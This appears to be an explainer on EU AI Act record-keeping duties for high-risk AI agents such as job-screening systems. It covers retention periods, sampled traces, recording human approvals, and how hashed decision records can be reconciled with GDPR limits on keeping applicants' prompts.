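Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers. Both apply only to logs under the organisation's control, so if a job-screening agent runs on its provider's servers, the employer that uses it should agree in the contract who keeps which logs. Six months may also be too short. A rejected applicant who complains after eight months could find that the logs have been deleted, even though the provider and the employer both met the six-month minimum.

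These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products covered by EU product-safety law.

The three articles do not require a particular log format or kind of storage, and they do not mention OpenTelemetry, traces, sampling or hash chains. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Logs from these systems must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

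Whether sampled traces are enough is therefore open to interpretation. A company that kept 10% of its agent's traces could argue that the system was capable of recording events, but it would struggle to show that its logs could identify risky situations in the other 90%. Keeping a full record of decisions and sampling only the debugging traces would be much easier to defend.

The Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and TinyFish points out that OpenTelemetry's conventions have no standard event for recording that a person exercised it. Outside biometric identification, Article 12 does not expressly require the name of the person who approved a decision. But a company that relies on approvals for oversight will struggle to prove they took place if it doesn't record them.

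### Keeping logs without keeping every prompt

Prompts to a job-screening agent contain applicants' names, work histories and perhaps details of their health. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company process only the personal data a purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act therefore does not permit a company to store every prompt indefinitely in case an auditor asks for it.

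The company could keep a short record of each decision, including a hash of the prompt, for the full period. It could store the prompt itself separately, give fewer people access to it, and set its own deletion date. Deleting the prompt would not break the hash chain, because the chain covers the prompt's hash and not its text. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a similar split.

Once the prompt is deleted, its hash can confirm that a copy from somewhere else is genuine, but it cannot be used to recover the prompt. If the applicant's complaint depends on what the model read, the auditor may be unable to resolve it. The company should therefore set the deletion date only after deciding how long people can challenge a decision, and should pause deletion for cases already in dispute.

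The short records can reveal personal information too. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared trace ID lets different services link a person's activities, and suggest using a different identifier for each service when those activities don't need to be linked. A hash can also reveal short or predictable content. There are only about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century, so anyone could hash them all to find the match. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps the number with the prompt and deletes both together.
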